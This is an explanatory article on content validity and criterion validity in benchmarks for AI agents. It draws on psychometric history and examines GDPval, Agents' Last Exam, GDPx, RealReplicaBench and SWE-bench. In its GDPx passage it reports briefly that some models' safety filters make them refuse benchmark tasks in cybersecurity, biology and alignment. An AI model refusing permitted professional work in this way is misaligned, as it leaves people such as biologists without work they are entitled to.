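# Content validity and criterion validity in benchmarks for AI agents

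## What content validity and criterion validity mean

A benchmark for AI agents is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Developers cite benchmark scores when they release a model, and companies use them to decide where to spend money. Regulators rely on them too. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, point to Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. All of these groups use scores to draw conclusions about something beyond the tasks in the set. Validity, which psychologists have long studied in tests for people, concerns whether the scores support those conclusions. There are two main ways to justify trust in a benchmark. Its designers can show that the tasks represent the work it is meant to measure (content validity), or someone can show that the scores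 match a real outcome outside the test (criterion validity).

An agent is an AI model that works through a task in steps, using tools and reacting to what they return. To fix a bug, for example, an agent might edit the relevant files, run the program, read the error messages and try again. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, instructions and memory during a test. A strong model can score poorly if its harness has a short time limit or no web browser, so a benchmark result always describes a model and a harness together. The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether the agent's result counts as a success. For a bug fix, the grader is usually a set of automatic checks, while for a slide deck it is more likely to be a human expert or a second AI model with a checklist.

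### Where the terms came from

According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, theorists from 1900 to 1950 saw validity as a fixed property of a test that they could express as a statistic. They usually used the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of measurements rise and fall together. In 1946, the psychologist Guilford wrote that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates" (quoted in Bandalos's 2018 textbook chapter, *Validity*).

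It was hard to find a measure worth correlating test scores with. Jenkins, who had helped the US Navy develop tests for selecting combat pilots, warned in 1946 that investigators tend to accept a convenient measure and learn too late that it covers a small, perhaps unimportant, part of the performance they wanted to measure. Examiners could score flying skill objectively, but judgement and emotional adjustment, which mattered at least as much, were much harder to score. Bandalos traces the idea of content validity to worries like this. For a school examination, how well the questions match what the pupils have learned is often more informative than how well the scores correlate with those from another examination.

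In 1954 the American Psychological Association published recommendations that named four types of validity: content, predictive, concurrent and construct. Cronbach and Meehl, two members of the committee responsible, explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) that a test has content validity when its items are a sample of a "universe" in which the investigator is interested. The investigator defines the universe and then samples from it systematically. For an agent benchmark, the universe is the domain, meaning the whole body of work the benchmark is supposed to represent. The evidence consists of a definition of the domain, an account of how the designers chose tasks from it, and the judgement of people who know the work that nothing important is missing. Conditions and scoring also matter, because a faithful task no longer represents the job if the time limit is unrealistic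 or the grading is lax. Designers can gather most of this evidence before any agent attempts a task.

To assess criterion validity, an investigator gives the test, obtains an independent measure of the outcome of interest (the criterion) for the same subjects, and correlates the two. The study concerns concurrent validity if the two measurements happen at about the same time, and predictive validity if the criterion is measured later. Cronbach and Meehl's example of concurrent validity is a multiple-choice spelling test that a school wants to substitute for dictation. The standard example of predictive validity is the SAT, the American college admission test, whose publishers want it to predict university grades. A concurrent study of agents might score ten of them on a benchmark and give them real support tickets in the same week. A predictive study might compare benchmark scores from March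 with the share of each agent's code changes that a company accepted by September. Good concurrent results do not guarantee good predictive ones, since both the work and the harness may change in the meantime.

The validity coefficient is the correlation between benchmark scores and a criterion across a set of agents. It depends on the order and relative spacing of the values, but not on their level. If three agents score 40%, 60% and 80% on a benchmark and complete 10%, 20% and 30% of the real work, the coefficient is a perfect 1, even though reading the scores as success rates on the real work would greatly overstate every agent's performance. Even a benchmark with a high coefficient has no incremental validity, meaning that it adds nothing to the prediction, if a general measure of ability already predicts the outcome just as well.

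Reliability is a different property, the degree to which repeated measurements or different judges agree. When the same agent passes 60% of the tasks on Monday and 45% on Tuesday, or when two graders disagree about every third result, the scores are too noisy to track any outcome closely. But highly reliable scores can still be wrong, as when a bathroom scale always reads five kilograms too heavy.

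### A typing test and a puzzle test

US employment law illustrates both kinds of evidence. Four federal agencies adopted the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), under which an employer whose test screens out a higher proportion of minority applicants must normally show that the test relates to the job. The employer can show content validity, for which the agencies' example is "a typing test for a typist", or criterion validity, which is a statistical relationship between test scores and measures of job performance. A test can have criterion validity without resembling the job. As Cronbach and Meehl put it, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about.

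An office might give two tests to forty newly hired typists and collect their supervisors' ratings a year later. The first is a typing test that uses letters and reports from the office's own files. It has content validity because it represents the typing part of the job well, but it lacks criterion validity if its scores don't correlate with the ratings. That could happen because the office hired only fast typists, so the remaining differences in speed are too small to matter, or because the supervisors were really rating punctuality. The second test consists of abstract puzzles about rotating shapes. It lacks content validity because nothing in it resembles the job. It would still have criterion validity if its scores correlated at 0.4 with the ratings, which could happen if people who solve such puzzles quickly also learn new software quickly.

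The missing correlation would be weak grounds for rejecting the typing test. Salaudeen and colleagues list restricted range (scores too similar to reveal a relationship) and criteria that omit relevant parts of performance among the standard risks in criterion studies. The puzzle test is weaker when applicants can practise for it. Practising for the typing test makes them better typists, but practising with rotating shapes may only raise their scores, and if enough applicants do it the correlation will fade. Cronbach and Meehl make the same distinction for schools, where they treat coaching that improves test taking but not schoolwork as a sign that the test is a poor measure. AI developers can train on material that resembles a public benchmark, so this is a serious problem for any benchmark supported only by a past correlation. Benchmarks made of realistic work are also vulnerable, because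 developers can train towards what a particular grader tends to reward.

Content validity is easy to confuse with face validity, which is only the appearance of measuring the right thing. A benchmark full of plausible emails, invoices and badly named spreadsheets looks like office work, but it represents office work poorly if every task comes from one area of accounting. A test can also work without looking right. Cronbach and Meehl point out that an expanding column of mercury doesn't look like a measure of hotness, yet the thermometer replaced the sense of touch that people had first checked it against. Realistic detail can even do harm. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick cautioned that "authentic" simulations contain contextual clues, some of which make a task easier or harder for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. For example, a folder name could give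 away which spreadsheet contains the error.

### Construct validity, and whether there is only one validity

For some claims, neither method works. Nobody can list all the tasks that make up "judgement", and no single outcome would satisfy everyone as a measure of it. Under the American guidelines, an employer can therefore defend a typing test by its content, but not a test of "judgment". Cronbach and Meehl developed the idea of construct validity for such cases. A construct is an attribute that cannot be observed directly, such as anxiety or reasoning ability, and construct validity is how well a score supports a claim about it.

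In Cronbach and Meehl's worked example, a test, X, correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. To use X to predict sweating, an investigator needs only that coefficient and a description of the study. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition. X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. This is convergent evidence, because measures of the same thing should correlate. X's correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible, which is discriminant evidence, because a measure of ambition should have correlated with them. The anxiety interpretation is supported because it fits a wider set of expected relationships, which Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network.

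They also showed how to put rough limits on how much of a test's variation reflects the construct it is meant to measure. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. If a supposed creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition excludes such knowledge, then at least 16% of the test's reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. If the test correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, then creativity accounts for, tentatively, at least 36% of the variation. Creativity's share would then be between 36% and 84%. AI evaluation can rarely set even limits this wide because, as Salaudeen and colleagues note, AI constructs still lack an explicit nomological network.

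Other theorists soon argued that construct validity should cover all of validity. In 1957 Loevinger dismissed the remaining types as ad hoc and compared criterion studies to learning to boil an egg by trial and error, without any chemistry. In Messick's version of the argument, the best known, validity is a judgement about what a score means and how people may use it. A test's content and its correlations with outcomes both contribute to that meaning, so they are evidence for one validity rather than separate kinds. Messick reduced the threats to validity to two. A test can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, or it can measure something irrelevant to it. Theorists also had a practical motive. Anastasi complained in 1986 that researchers were ticking off the three types like a checklist, whatever the test was for. The joint standards of the main American testing bodies now call validity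 "a unitary concept" and refer to types of evidence.

Lissitz and Samuelsen disagreed in 2007, arguing for keeping the kinds of validity apart and matching the evidence to the test's purpose. As Salaudeen and colleagues summarise the case, a framework centred on construct validity undervalues practical usefulness. A test that reliably predicts another outcome may be good enough for that purpose even though theorists still dispute what it measures. A published reply, *Terminology, Emphasis, and Utility in Validation* (2008), conceded that test developers may choose to interpret their scores narrowly, as statements about how well people perform a certain kind of task. However, this interpretation cannot support anything richer, and the developers should label the test accordingly.

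The dispute matters less for agent benchmarks than it might seem, because both camps want the evidence to fit the interpretation. The separate names are still worth keeping because reading through a task list to check content validity is different work from following up a year of accepted code changes to check criterion validity, and a mistake in one may not show up in the other. Bandalos describes the "nominalistic fallacy", the assumption that a test measures something because its name implies that it does. Benchmarks with "reasoning" or "intelligence" in their titles invite this mistake.

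### One score, three claims

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". In an example from Bandalos, a spelling test for eight-year-olds can show which children need more practice but is useless as a measure of their intelligence. Borsboom and colleagues object that a score has endless possible interpretations, and they prefer the older question of whether a test measures what it purports to measure. For benchmarks, it is more practical to apply validity to inferences, because the people who draw conclusions from a score are often not the people who published it.

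Salaudeen and colleagues turn this principle into a procedure. They first ask whether a claim concerns something observable (a criterion) or a construct. They then ask whether the benchmark measured that same thing. If it did not, they ask whether the link between what was measured and what is claimed is direct or runs through a construct. The answers determine which evidence matters most. Besides the types above, their scheme includes external validity, which is whether a result holds in other settings, and consequential validity, which concerns the real-world effects of acting on a score. Their running example is a system that scores well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

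| What the claim is about | Example | Evidence that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| The thing the benchmark measured | It will solve other Olympiad problems | Content and external validity |
| A different, observable outcome | It will answer textbook questions in linear algebra | Criterion validity, as well as content and external |
| A different outcome, without data on the link | It reasons well mathematically, so it will answer the textbook questions | Construct validity of the middle step, as well as content and external |
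| A construct | It reasons well mathematically | Construct validity above all, with support from the other kinds |

They apply the scheme to GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions, which is decent content evidence for a claim about answering questions of that type. For a claim about scientific question answering in general, they find no evidence that GPQA scores predict later performance on specialised assessments. For a claim about reasoning, they cannot tell whether the benchmark measures reasoning or memorised knowledge. They describe their gradings as subjective, and the order of the framework's questions is more useful than the gradings.

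Suppose, then, that an agent scores 60% on a benchmark of office tasks, and that a manager draws three conclusions.

**"It can do 60% of this work"** is the claim closest to the measurement, and it depends mainly on content validity. The tasks must represent the manager's work, in proportion, and the agent must perform under similar conditions with a similar harness. Salaudeen and colleagues treat criterion validity as trivially satisfied when the claim and the measurement have the same object. That holds only if the grader accepts what the manager would accept. If it passes work that the office would send back, the benchmark has measured something else, and the manager needs a comparison with real decisions. The percentage also depends on the unit. If the agent passes six one-hour tasks and fails four six-hour tasks, it has done 60% of the tasks but 20% of the hours.

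To support the claim **"It is better than the other agent,"** the scores need only put the agents in the right order, so a benchmark that overstates both agents' ability equally may still be adequate. But the gap has to be larger than the noise. With 100 independent tasks, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points (the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100). If the other agent scored 55% on a different set of 100, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so a lead of 5 is weak evidence. Running both agents on the same tasks, several times each, usually helps. If "better" means better at the job, the manager also needs criterion evidence that the order on the benchmark matches the order at work. Similarly, the American *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), as codified in the eCFR, cautions that evidence good enough for a pass/fail screen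 may be insufficient for ranking candidates.

The claim that the agent "will save us money" is a prediction about cost, a criterion the benchmark did not measure, so even a representative set of tasks cannot settle it. For example, a person might complete a task for $100, while an agent that scores 60% costs $5 per attempt, plus $30 to check the result. If the checker catches every failure and a person redoes those tasks from scratch, the average cost is 5 + 30 + 0.4 × 100, or $75, and the office saves a quarter. If checking costs $60 instead, the average rises to $105 and the office loses money, although the agent's score is the same. Supporting the claim requires predictive evidence from a trial in the manager's own office that records fees, checking time, repairs and the errors that nobody caught. Consequential validity also matters, because replacing staff on the basis of the score has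 effects that these calculations leave out. Messick similarly argued that employers and schools may need to back general evidence about what a score means with specific evidence that the test is relevant and useful in their own setting.

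## Choosing tasks that represent the work

Whether a score of 60% means that an agent can do 60% of the work depends on how the benchmark's designers defined the domain and which parts of it they chose to test. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes both decisions in unusual detail. GDPval is OpenAI's test of professional work. A model receives a request, usually with reference files, and has to produce a finished document, spreadsheet, slide deck or drawing. Experts in the occupation then rank the result against a human professional's version, without labels showing which is which.

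### How OpenAI chose GDPval's tasks

GDPval covers every sector of the US economy that contributed more than 5% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the second quarter of 2024. The nine sectors range from real estate at 13.8% to information at 5.4%, and together they make up about 76% of GDP. Construction and transport are among the sectors that fell below the threshold.

Within each sector, the team took the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay (roughly the number of people employed times their average salary). Retail supplied only four, so the final list has 44 occupations. Many occupations exist in several sectors, so the team assigned each one to the sector that employs the most people in that occupation. General and operations managers, for example, work in almost every sector but count as retail.

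Choosing occupations sector by sector spreads the tasks across the economy, but it also lets in some very small occupations. Concierges, who earn a total of $1.8 billion a year, are on the list because they ranked fifth in real estate. Project management specialists ranked fifth in professional services with $109 billion, so an occupation in that sector could have earned fifty times as much as concierges and still been left out.

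Patwardhan and colleagues used O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and the tasks and activities they involve, to decide which occupations were mainly digital. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled each task as digital or non-digital. The team then weighted each task by its O\*NET ratings for frequency, importance and relevance, dividing each rating by its maximum (7, 5 and 100) and taking the average. A task with ratings of 3.5, 4 and 90 would get a weight of (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.9) ÷ 3, or about 0.73. An occupation counted as digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its total weight. The team checked the results against an established economic measure of what jobs involve, and found that occupations with more digital tasks scored higher on non-routine mental work and lower on manual work. That is good evidence for the labels, though it doesn't show that 60% is the right threshold.

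Whether a benchmark includes registered nurses depends on how much physical work it allows in an occupation. Nurses meet GDPval's requirement that at least 60% of an occupation's weighted tasks be digital, and they are its largest health care occupation by total pay, at $323 billion. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark set in a software company, excludes them because the job requires extensive physical labour. Either choice is reasonable for a job that involves both patients and paperwork. But a high GDPval score for nursing reflects only the paperwork, and up to 40% of the weighted tasks in any of the 44 occupations may go untested.

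OpenAI then recruited people who had done these jobs. Applicants needed at least four years' experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Fewer than one in ten contributed tasks. Those who did had 14 years' experience on average, and their past employers include Goldman Sachs, Boeing and the US Department of Justice. They came from companies of different sizes, but people with this much experience probably remember different tasks from the ones newcomers do.

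Each expert wrote requests based on real work, supplied the finished product and matched the request to O\*NET's task list for the occupation, so that the team could check how much of the job the requests covered. OpenAI's models screened the submissions for errors and omissions. A generalist reviewer then checked that each task met the project's requirements, and a reviewer from the expert's occupation judged whether it was representative and whether a colleague could complete it with the material provided. A third reviewer worked with the expert until the task was good enough. Each task received at least three human reviews, and the average was five. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI released 220 of them, five per occupation.

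One of the automatic checks flagged tasks that looked too simple, such as those that take five minutes. Filtering out these tasks makes the benchmark harder, but it also removes a lot of what people do in an office. Half of the tasks in the full set take an expert four hours or more. Models won most often on tasks that take under two hours, so including a realistic number of short tasks would probably have raised their scores.

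Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval also leaves out physical work and tasks that need proprietary software, personal data, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication between people. Its tasks come with context that workers normally have to find for themselves. These gaps are small for some occupations, but communication between people is most of the job for customer service representatives, who are on GDPval's list with total pay of $124 billion.

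### Weighting the kinds of task

OpenAI used pay to select the occupations but gave each the same number of tasks. A simple average over tasks therefore gives concierges the same weight as general and operations managers, whose total pay is about 265 times as high. Weighting the 44 occupations by pay, which totals about $3 trillion a year, would raise these managers' share of the score from 2.3% to about 16%.

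In general, a score for a whole domain is a weighted mean over the kinds of task in it:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the agent's pass rate on the first kind of task and w₁ is that kind's share of the work. The shares add up to 1. For example, suppose an insurance office is choosing between two agents for a job that consists of 70% routine cases, 20% disputes and 10% audits.

| | Routine cases | Disputes | Audits | Score with equal weights | Score with the job's weights |
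|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the job | 70% | 20% | 10% | | |
| Agent A | 90% | 40% | 20% | 50% | 73% |
| Agent B | 75% | 70% | 60% | 68% | 72.5% |

With equal weights, B leads by 18 points. With the job's weights, A scores 0.7 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 73%, and B scores 0.7 × 75 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.1 × 60 = 72.5%. The office should treat the agents as equal, because half a point is well within the noise of any benchmark of normal size and within the error of the weights. If routine cases made up 69% of the job instead of 70%, and disputes were still twice as common as audits, the agents would tie almost exactly.

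The shares above are based on the number of cases, but a dispute might take four times as long as a routine case, and an audit ten times as long. Routine cases would then fill only 28% of the working hours, disputes 32% and audits 40%. Weighted by hours, A scores 46% and B 67%, so B is the better choice for an office that wants to free up staff time. An office that worries mostly about expensive mistakes would need to weight each kind of case by the cost of a failure.

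A benchmark does not have to contain 70 routine cases for every 10 audits. With 100 tasks in those proportions, A's pass rate on audits would be based on 10 tasks and have a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Dividing the 100 tasks equally among the three kinds reduces that to about 7 points. If the designers then apply the job's weights to the score, the standard error of A's overall result rises only from about 3.6 to 4.1 points. Equal numbers of tasks can be a sensible design, as long as the designers publish the pass rate for each kind so that readers can apply their own weights.

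Benchmarks often use equal numbers of tasks from each profession. *APEX-Agents* (2026) has 480 professional services tasks, with 160 each from investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. A bank or a law firm should look at its own third of the results, since the overall average weights all three professions equally. Weights can also change which model ranks first. In GDPval's original results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on every type of file except plain text, where GPT-5 led. A company that mainly needs slides could reasonably have chosen a different model than a company that mainly needs plain text.

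### Which domain to represent

Before designers can look up the shares, they need to decide whose work the benchmark should represent. Recent benchmarks have given very different answers.

Patwardhan and colleagues started from the economy because they wanted a measure that doesn't depend on how people use AI today. They point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread, so adoption figures lag behind what a technology can do. A benchmark that covers large occupations from the top down can show that models are good at some kind of work before many people in that occupation have tried them. This is a strong argument for using such a benchmark if a government wants early warning of changes in the labour market.

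Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, also want a benchmark that tracks economic impact, and they began with official data on occupations. However, they deliberately avoided choosing industries by economic rank. They took all 1,016 occupations in O\*NET and had GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, screen them for expert work whose main results are produced at a computer and can be checked objectively. This left 117 occupation codes. The team grouped them by field, method and product into 51 subdomains, then added four more for new kinds of digital work missing from the official classification, which dates from 2018.

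Agents' Last Exam includes tasks from all 55 subdomains, mainly to fill gaps left by earlier benchmarks. When its team mapped 16 major earlier benchmarks onto the same list, 13 of the subdomains had no tasks. More than 250 experts helped develop the new benchmark, many by submitting projects that had taken them days or weeks. Of its 1,490 task instances, 960 came from outside submissions and the team commissioned the other 530, so the number in each subdomain partly reflects who volunteered. The average score across all tasks therefore can't be read as a share of the economy's computer work, even though the categories come from economic data.

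A company that already runs an agent can sample from its customers' requests instead. Alibaba.com, a marketplace for trade between businesses, did this for RealReplicaBench (later renamed CommerceAgentBench). *说一个反常识的真相，Agent如今在真实工作场景的成功率依然很低*, an article by the Chinese blogger 数字生命卡兹克 on agents' low success rates at real work, reports that the team extracted 200,000 workflows from about 1.6 million complete conversations and condensed them into roughly 2,000 with high commercial value. From these they kept 107 tasks that they could reproduce and that had checkable results. In one task, the agent must find the cheapest way to ship electronics from Dongguan to Dallas within 30 days. In another, it must list a yoga mat for sale, which includes choosing the right pictures from a folder of photographs with automatically generated file names.

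Alibaba.com's president explained the reasons for this approach in a *Fortune* commentary, *AI agents can talk, but can they actually do the work?* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang argues that real commerce is messier than the skills that general benchmarks measure, and that a ranking based on general reasoning is a poor guide to which system will do a particular commercial job well. The benchmark's own results support the second point, since no model led in every category. The model that ranked first on requests for quotes and market research fell behind on claims and on checking that listings comply with the rules. The mix of categories among the 107 tasks therefore affects which model ranks first overall.

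That mix may differ a lot from what customers ask for. Only about one in 1,900 workflows corresponds to a task in the final set, and the selection was far from random. Filtering by commercial value favours large orders over everyday questions, and filtering by whether the team could check the result favours tasks with definite answers. Zhang recommends keeping a person involved in complicated negotiations and unusual compliance questions, which are hard to check automatically.

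Designers can avoid some of this distortion by including tasks that a program can't check, but they must then rely on judges to score them. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from real requests to scientific agents, compares itself with RealClawBench, which has 281 tasks taken from developers' sessions with an agent. RealClawBench's designers tried to preserve the original distribution of tasks, but they kept only those whose results a program could check. K-Bench has no such requirement, so its distribution stays intact, but its scores depend entirely on the quality of the judges.

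A usage log contains only the tasks people have already chosen to give an agent, so even a perfect sample of it will miss the rest of their work. If small businesses never trust an agent with their tax returns, tax returns will be missing from the log, however much time the businesses spend on them. Logs are therefore the best source for a company that wants to know how well a new model will serve its current users, but a poor source for estimating how much of those users' work AI could do.

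In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis call it a mistake to select domains by percentage of GDP or from O\*NET's categories. They argue that AI's impact is very unevenly distributed, and that for many tasks the best models are already not worth their price. In their view, anyone who wants to follow progress at the frontier should test the fields where the strongest models will matter most. Their benchmark, GDPx, therefore leaves out government and real estate, two of GDPval's nine sectors. Its 206 tasks, made with 14 specialist data suppliers, cover 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law, quantitative trading and recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI).

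Using difficult tasks, as GDPx does, is a good way to test what the most expensive models add, but that is a narrower question than whether the tasks represent the work. If a cheap model can already handle most of a receptionist's paperwork, testing the most expensive models on it reveals little about why anyone would pay for them. GDPx also leaves plenty of room for improvement. The best model scored 12% when SemiAnalysis launched it at the start of November 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% by the end of the month. But Kan and colleagues chose the fields by forecasting where AI will have the greatest impact, and official statistics cannot confirm a forecast. Choosing difficult tasks can also make a benchmark less representative of its domain. A set of legal tasks that almost every model fails may distinguish models very well but be unlike a lawyer's typical week.

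GDPx also shows that the choice of domains can continue after a benchmark is published. Some models' safety filters make them refuse tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so Kan and colleagues produced a second leaderboard that drops those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. They think either version could be called correct. Dropping a field gives it a weight of zero, which makes sense for comparing the models' underlying abilities, but a biologist who needs a model that will answer should prefer the first version.

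### Checking whether the tasks represent the domain

Once designers have chosen a domain, they can ask people who know the work whether the tasks belong in it. The industrial psychologist Charles Lawshe proposed a simple way to put a number on their answers in 1975. Each member of a panel rates a task as essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. If N is the number of experts and nₑ is the number who choose "essential", the content validity ratio is

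(nₑ − N/2) ÷ (N/2)

The content validity ratio is 1 if every expert on a panel considers a task essential, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if none do. If 8 of 10 experts consider it essential, the ratio is (8 − 5) ÷ 5, or 0.6. A panel this small can reach 0.6 by chance. If all ten experts decided by coin toss, eight or more would call the task essential about 5.5% of the time. With a thousand candidate tasks, around 55 would reach 0.6 by luck, so designers who use the ratio need larger panels or a higher threshold.

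A more serious weakness is that the ratio assesses only the tasks already in the benchmark. In the insurance office, a panel could give every routine case and every dispute a perfect 1 without noticing that the benchmark contains no audits. GDPval's ratings have the same limitation. Experts rated how representative its tasks were, and the average for the full set was 4.43 out of 5. This suggests that most tasks look like real work to people in the occupation, but it cannot show that the 30 tasks for each occupation cover the whole job. OpenAI also drew most of its reviewers from the pool of experts who wrote the tasks, so reviewers and writers may have had the same blind spots. A separate panel would be more likely to find gaps if it listed the main parts of the job before seeing any tasks.

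Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, looked for gaps on a much larger scale. They compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with O\*NET, using two classifications. One divides work into 23 job families, such as management and law, with occupations and specific tasks beneath them. The other contains 41 activities that occur in many occupations, such as getting information or working with computers. Wang and colleagues call these activities skills.

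Mapping every task would have been expensive, and many benchmarks contain thousands of similar ones. The team therefore drew tasks in batches of five and stopped when new batches added very little, which left 10,288 tasks. GPT-5 read each one and listed all the relevant categories. The team then calculated coverage:

coverage = categories that at least one task touches ÷ all categories in the classification

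In the paper's notation, coverage is |φ(E)| ÷ |P(T)|, where φ(E) is the set of paths through the classification T that the tasks E touch, and P(T) is the set of all its paths. Together the 43 benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 job families in the domain classification (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 activities in the skill classification (85.4%). Skill coverage is higher because one task can involve several general activities while belonging to a single occupation.

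The results depend on how GPT-5 classified the tasks, so people checked a sample, but the paper gives two different accounts of this check. In the main text, two annotators examined 90 tasks, and agreement was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. In the appendix, three graduate students examined 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with the model 92% and 93% of the time. Both accounts suggest that the classifications are good enough for broad conclusions, although people may be more likely to accept a suggested category than to choose the same one themselves.

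GDPval offers a rough independent check. OpenAI mapped the same 220 released tasks to O\*NET's 41 activities and counted 26 activities, or 63.4%, while the figure from Wang and colleagues corresponds to 24. The two teams used different methods and reached similar totals, but they may not have counted the same activities.

Benchmark tasks are heavily concentrated in the computer and mathematical job family, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment by Wang and colleagues' calculation. Management accounts for only 1.4% of the examples, architecture and engineering for 0.7%, and law for 0.3%. Yet they estimate that 88% of management work is digital, as is about 70% of the work in both architecture and engineering and law. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a news summary of the study, gives a higher count for management, 676 examples, which would be about 3.5% of the total. Either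 share is small given that, according to the same summary, managers' total pay is $1.3 trillion a year, compared with $564 billion for computer and mathematical workers.

Benchmarks also concentrate on a narrow set of skills, mainly getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment after weighting by how important each activity is in each job. Very few of their tasks involve interacting with other people. Wang and colleagues attribute this to designers' preference for work that is easy to describe in writing and easy to check. The selection of RealReplicaBench's 107 tasks from a much larger collection shows how this can happen even when designers start with real requests.

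The numbers also depend on what an AI model, following its instructions, classifies as digital work. Wang and colleagues counted 743 occupations with tasks that involve computer use, while Sun and colleagues, who also required expertise and checkable results, kept 117 occupation codes. A benchmark that covers much of the second list could cover only a small share of the first.

A high coverage figure is weak evidence that a benchmark represents a domain, because a single task is enough to cover a category. A benchmark with 1,000 programming tasks and one task from each of the other 22 job families would have 100% domain coverage, although nearly 98% of the score would come from programming. In the study, management counts as covered although it accounts for only 1.4% of the examples. One task can also cover several families, and 77.1% of the tasks in the study belong to more than one domain.

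Comparing each kind of task's share of the benchmark with its share of the job is more informative than measuring coverage alone. The overlap is found by taking the smaller of the two shares for each kind of task and adding the results. If the insurance office's work is 70% routine cases, 20% disputes and 10% audits, and its benchmark contains equal numbers of each, the overlap is 33 + 20 + 10, or 63%, even though coverage is 100%. Reweighting the scores can correct the mismatch, but it can't make up for kinds of task that the benchmark leaves out.

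Coverage also depends on how finely the classification divides the work. GDPval's released tasks touch 47.8% of the job families, the highest figure for any of the 43 benchmarks, and more than half of the activities, but by OpenAI's count they touch only 208 of 1,470 specific O\*NET tasks, or 14%. A benchmark with many tasks can still have narrow coverage. WebShop has 12,251 online shopping tasks and touches 8.7% of the job families. For a claim about a particular occupation, the finest level is usually the most informative, since a lawyer who can draft a contract may be bad at preparing a witness.

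A single task also gives little information about how well an agent performs in a category. An agent that would pass 30% of all legal tasks has a 30% chance of passing the only one in the benchmark. Five tasks per occupation, as in GDPval's released set, are better, but an agent with a true pass rate of 55% would still pass all five about 5% of the time. OpenAI ran each model three times on every task and had three experts grade each result, which reduces the noise from individual attempts and graders. This repetition doesn't add tasks, so the results for a single occupation still depend heavily on which five OpenAI chose.

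A task can belong to the right category and still be much easier than the work it represents. Wang and colleagues distinguish between relevance, which their mapping measures, and representativeness, which also requires a realistic scope, context and level of complexity. They included two benchmarks of physical work, but warn that instructions in this area are often as simple as "pick up trash". Such a task would count as cleaning work without testing whether a robot could clean a building.

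## Turning real work into tasks that can be graded

Even a well-chosen piece of work is rarely ready to use as a test. A manager's request may be two lines long and assume knowledge of last month's meeting, and the manager may recognise a good answer only on seeing it. To make such work gradable, designers usually write out the request in full, remove the colleagues who would have answered questions, give the agent one attempt, replace live systems with frozen copies and drop anything whose result they can't check. Each change has a good reason, but together they can produce a task quite unlike the original job. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, is an example of this, even though its tasks come from detailed records of real work.

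### One SWE-bench item, from issue to score

GitHub is a website where programmers store and discuss code. A user who finds a bug can describe it in an "issue". Someone then proposes a fix in a pull request, which contains the changed code and often new tests, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They ran those tests on the code before and after the fix, and dropped any pull request where no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the original number.

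In one of these items, a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reports that a setting called "copy" has no effect and asks whether they are missing something. The agent receives this text and the repository (all the project's files) as it was before the fix. Issues in SWE-bench average 195 words and repositories about 438,000 lines, so finding the right place to edit is much of the work. The agent submits its changes as a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove.

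The harness applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the agent never sees. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after, so they check whether the patch has broken anything else. An item counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and the agent's score is the percentage of items it resolves.

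The hidden test for the scikit-learn item requires a warning that the setting is unused, has been deprecated since version 0.22 and will be removed in version 0.24. The issue doesn't mention a warning, and the contributors agreed on its exact wording in the pull request discussion, which the agent can't read. An agent that made the setting work, as the user might have wanted, would fail. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the item as nearly impossible.

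The same procedure can also produce a fair task. In an item from SymPy, an algebra library, the issue includes a short expression that crashes the program, and the hidden test runs that expression and checks the answer. The developers who reviewed this item for OpenAI found the request clear and thought the test would accept any valid solution.

### What changes along the way

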